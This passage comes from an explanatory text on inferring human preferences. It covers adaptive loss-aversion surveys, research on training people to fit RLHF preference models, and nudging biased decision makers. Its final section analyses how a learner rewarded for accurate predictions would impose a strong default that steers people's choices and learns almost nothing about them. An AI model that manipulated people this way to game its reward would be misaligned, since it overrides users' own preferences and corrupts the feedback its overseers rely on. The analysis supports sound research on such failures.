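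A single gamble can't separate the two attitudes. Both people in the table below turn down an even chance of winning $10 or losing $5, but they answer differently when a question involves no losses.

| Person | Even chance of winning $10 or losing $5, or nothing | Even chance of $10 or nothing, or $4 for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral about risk, strongly loss averse (ρ = 1, λ = 2.2) | nothing | gamble |
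| Risk averse, mildly loss averse (ρ = 0.5, λ = 1.5) | nothing | $4 |

About half of the 3,000 participants in three surveys, chosen to represent the US population, were loss tolerant. In the main survey, 57% were, compared with 32% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. On one question, 60% of the main sample accepted an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, a gamble that loses money on average, compared with 28% of the students. Expert economists had predicted about 30% for both groups.

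The participants didn't simply enjoy gambling, since only 39% of them took an even chance of $15 or nothing over a certain $5.90.

The choice of questions may explain why earlier research found less loss tolerance. DOSE began with the assumption that people were strongly loss averse (an average λ of 2.3), but it offered gambles that lose money on average to people whose answers suggested otherwise. An earlier Dutch study offered 56 gambles, none of which lost money on average, so a person could accept all of them without revealing that they were strongly loss tolerant. Another possible reason is that most other studies had used students.

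Chapman and colleagues checked whether the way they presented the choices had produced the result. A shorter set of questions put the certain amount before the gamble instead of after it, and 47% of the main sample was still classified as loss tolerant. They attribute the lower figure to the shorter set having fewer answers to outweigh the initial assumption. They also tested a model in which participants counted the money they had just received, so that no outcome was a loss. It predicted at most 59% of choices correctly, while the original model predicted 91% in the shorter set and 74% in the longer one. This suggests that people responded to whether an outcome was described as a gain or a loss, though whether they were wrong to do so is a normative question.

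The estimates were fairly stable. When a group of participants repeated the questions about six months later, the correlation between the two estimates of each person's λ was 0.40, close to the 0.44 for attitudes to risk. According to *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, the method is about twice as accurate in simulations as established methods. In a survey of 2,000 Americans, it was also quicker and gave more stable results.

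Other researchers have used adaptive questions to study patience. In *Estimating Time Preferences from Budget Set Choices Using Optimal Adaptive Design*, Imai and Camerer (2016) had people divide money between an earlier and a later date, and used simulated people to check how quickly the method recovered known parameters. Cavagnaro's *On the functional form of temporal discounting* used adaptive questions to find which discounting curve fits people best, first in simulation and then with human participants.

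The best question depends on which explanations remain. Suppose one person discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of a payment t days away by 1 + 0.2t. Another has the quasi-hyperbolic present bias described earlier, with β = 0.84 and δ = 0.99. Both take €10 today over €11 tomorrow, and both wait for the €11 if the two payments are 100 days later. The long delay, which distinguished present bias from steady impatience, therefore can't tell these two people apart. A one-day delay can, by offering €10 tomorrow or €11 the day after. The hyperbolic person still takes the €10, because they value €11 in two days the same as €9.43 tomorrow, while the other person now waits for the €11.

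Adaptive questions also give people a reason to answer strategically. Someone who works out that refusing gambles leads to better offers could refuse ones they would otherwise accept. Chapman and colleagues say this doesn't seem to happen in practice. Their participants received no feedback until the end, which would have made such a strategy hard to learn.

### Training people to fit the model

A learner can try to make people behave more like its model of them, instead of improving the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using people's comparisons of two routes in a simple delivery game. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which includes the training on comparisons described earlier.) A player loses 1 point for each move, and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination.

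A learner has to assume what people mean when they prefer one route to another. Suppose a vehicle starts six moves from its destination. One route takes it three moves further away and picks up a coin, scoring −2. The other takes it three moves closer, scoring −3. Someone who adds up the points scored so far prefers the first route. Someone who considers where each route leads prefers the second, because it leaves the vehicle three moves from its destination instead of nine. If the learner assumes that people add up points when they actually judge routes by where they lead, it may conclude that people dislike coins.

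Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards each way of judging. They displayed the relevant score for each route, taught people to calculate it, or reworded the question. They asked which route had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage people to count points, and which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage them to look ahead. The table shows whether people's answers fitted the intended model significantly better than those of a control group.

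| Change | People in each group | Counting points | Judging the quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | 39–43 | yes | yes |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | yes | yes |
| Teaching it in one game, then testing in another | 10 | yes | no |
| Rewording the question | 9 | yes, slightly | no |

Displaying the score only tested what is possible, because calculating it requires the reward that the learner is trying to find. The other results come from small groups, and the statistical tests treated each answer as separate evidence, even though up to 500 answers came from the same ten people. A few unusual participants could therefore have had a large influence.

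Rewording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked which path people would prefer "to start with". They wanted people to judge paths by how they turned out, including by luck. Instead, the answers moved significantly closer to a model in which people judge the decision itself and ignore luck.

Answers that fitted a model better didn't always produce a better inferred reward. After people had learned to count points, their answers fitted the point-counting model much better, but the rewards inferred from them led to good driving less often than those inferred from the control group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in what can be inferred about the reward from such answers. In most of the other comparisons, the inferred rewards improved.

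In the two-game experiment, untrained people's answers fitted the decision-quality model better than trained people's answers fitted the points model, so changing the learner's assumption would have worked better there than training people.

These questions aren't frames in Goldin and Reck's sense, because one asks about immediate outcomes and the other about good decisions. A person can answer them differently without making a mistake. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking both, since the two answers together reveal more than either alone. For example, people would say that winning a lottery is better than losing, but they might also say that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

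As in several earlier studies, people pursued assigned goals. If they judged by their own values, it would be harder to tell whether training had helped them express what they wanted or had taught them what to say.

### Steering people through their biases

*Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, by Yu and Ho, studies how to change an environment to influence what people do, without trying to learn what they want. A designer with a limited budget can either alter the rewards in advance or offer a bonus at the moment of choice, which Yu and Ho call a nudge. The designer needs a model of the person's bias to predict which changes will work. Yu and Ho prove that a designer who wrongly assumes the person is rational may achieve almost none of what a designer who accounts for the bias could.

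Suppose someone can keep scrolling on their phone, which is worth 3 to them now, or go to bed, which is worth 1 now and 10 tomorrow. If they consider only the present, they keep scrolling. Knowing about this bias is useful to an app's designer, whether the designer wants to help the user or keep them scrolling. A designer who wants to help can get the user to bed by adding an immediate bonus of just over 2 for going. A designer who wants to keep a far-sighted user scrolling would have to offer a bonus of more than 8, but the short-sighted user will keep scrolling without one.

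To test their methods, Yu and Ho recruited 300 online workers to collect points on a ten-by-ten grid. The workers could see only the rewards within one, two or three squares, so their short-sightedness came from the display. Altering the rewards gained an average of 142.9 points over the unaltered game, and nudges gained 119.2. Subtracting the penalties for making these changes, 73.7 and 50.3 points respectively, leaves a net gain of about 69 points either way. The designer and the workers had the same goal in this experiment, so it shows that such changes can help people. Yu and Ho tested opposing goals only in simulation, where steering still worked but generally needed a larger budget.

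The workers' moves matched the short-sighted model's predictions 53.8% of the time in the unaltered game, 54.2% with altered rewards and 68.7% with nudges. Yu and Ho suggest that the rise came from the messages that accompanied the nudges, which directed workers to the moves the model predicted by telling them where they could earn a bonus.

This could be a problem for a learner that chooses how to present options and earns its own reward for correct predictions. Suppose a person is equally likely to prefer A or B. If the learner explains the options and gives the person plenty of time, they choose their favourite 95% of the time. With an ordinary presentation, they do so 80% of the time. The learner can also make A such a strong default that the person chooses it 95% of the time if they prefer A and 90% of the time if they prefer B.

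| Presentation | Correct predictions before learning the person's taste | Correct predictions afterwards | Bits about their taste from one choice | How often they get their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and unhurried | 50% | 95% | 0.71 | 95% |
| Ordinary | 50% | 80% | 0.28 | 80% |
| Strong default | 92.5% | 92.5% | 0.007 | 52.5% |

A learner designed to gain information will choose the clear presentation, which also serves the person best. If it is designed instead to make its next prediction as accurate as possible, it will choose the strong default and learn almost nothing about what the person wants. For accuracy over a long period, the clear presentation is slightly better, because the learner can first learn the person's taste and then predict correctly 95% of the time. But if the learner could find a default that 99% of people accepted whatever they preferred, its predictions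 would be more accurate if it kept using that default, however long it watched.
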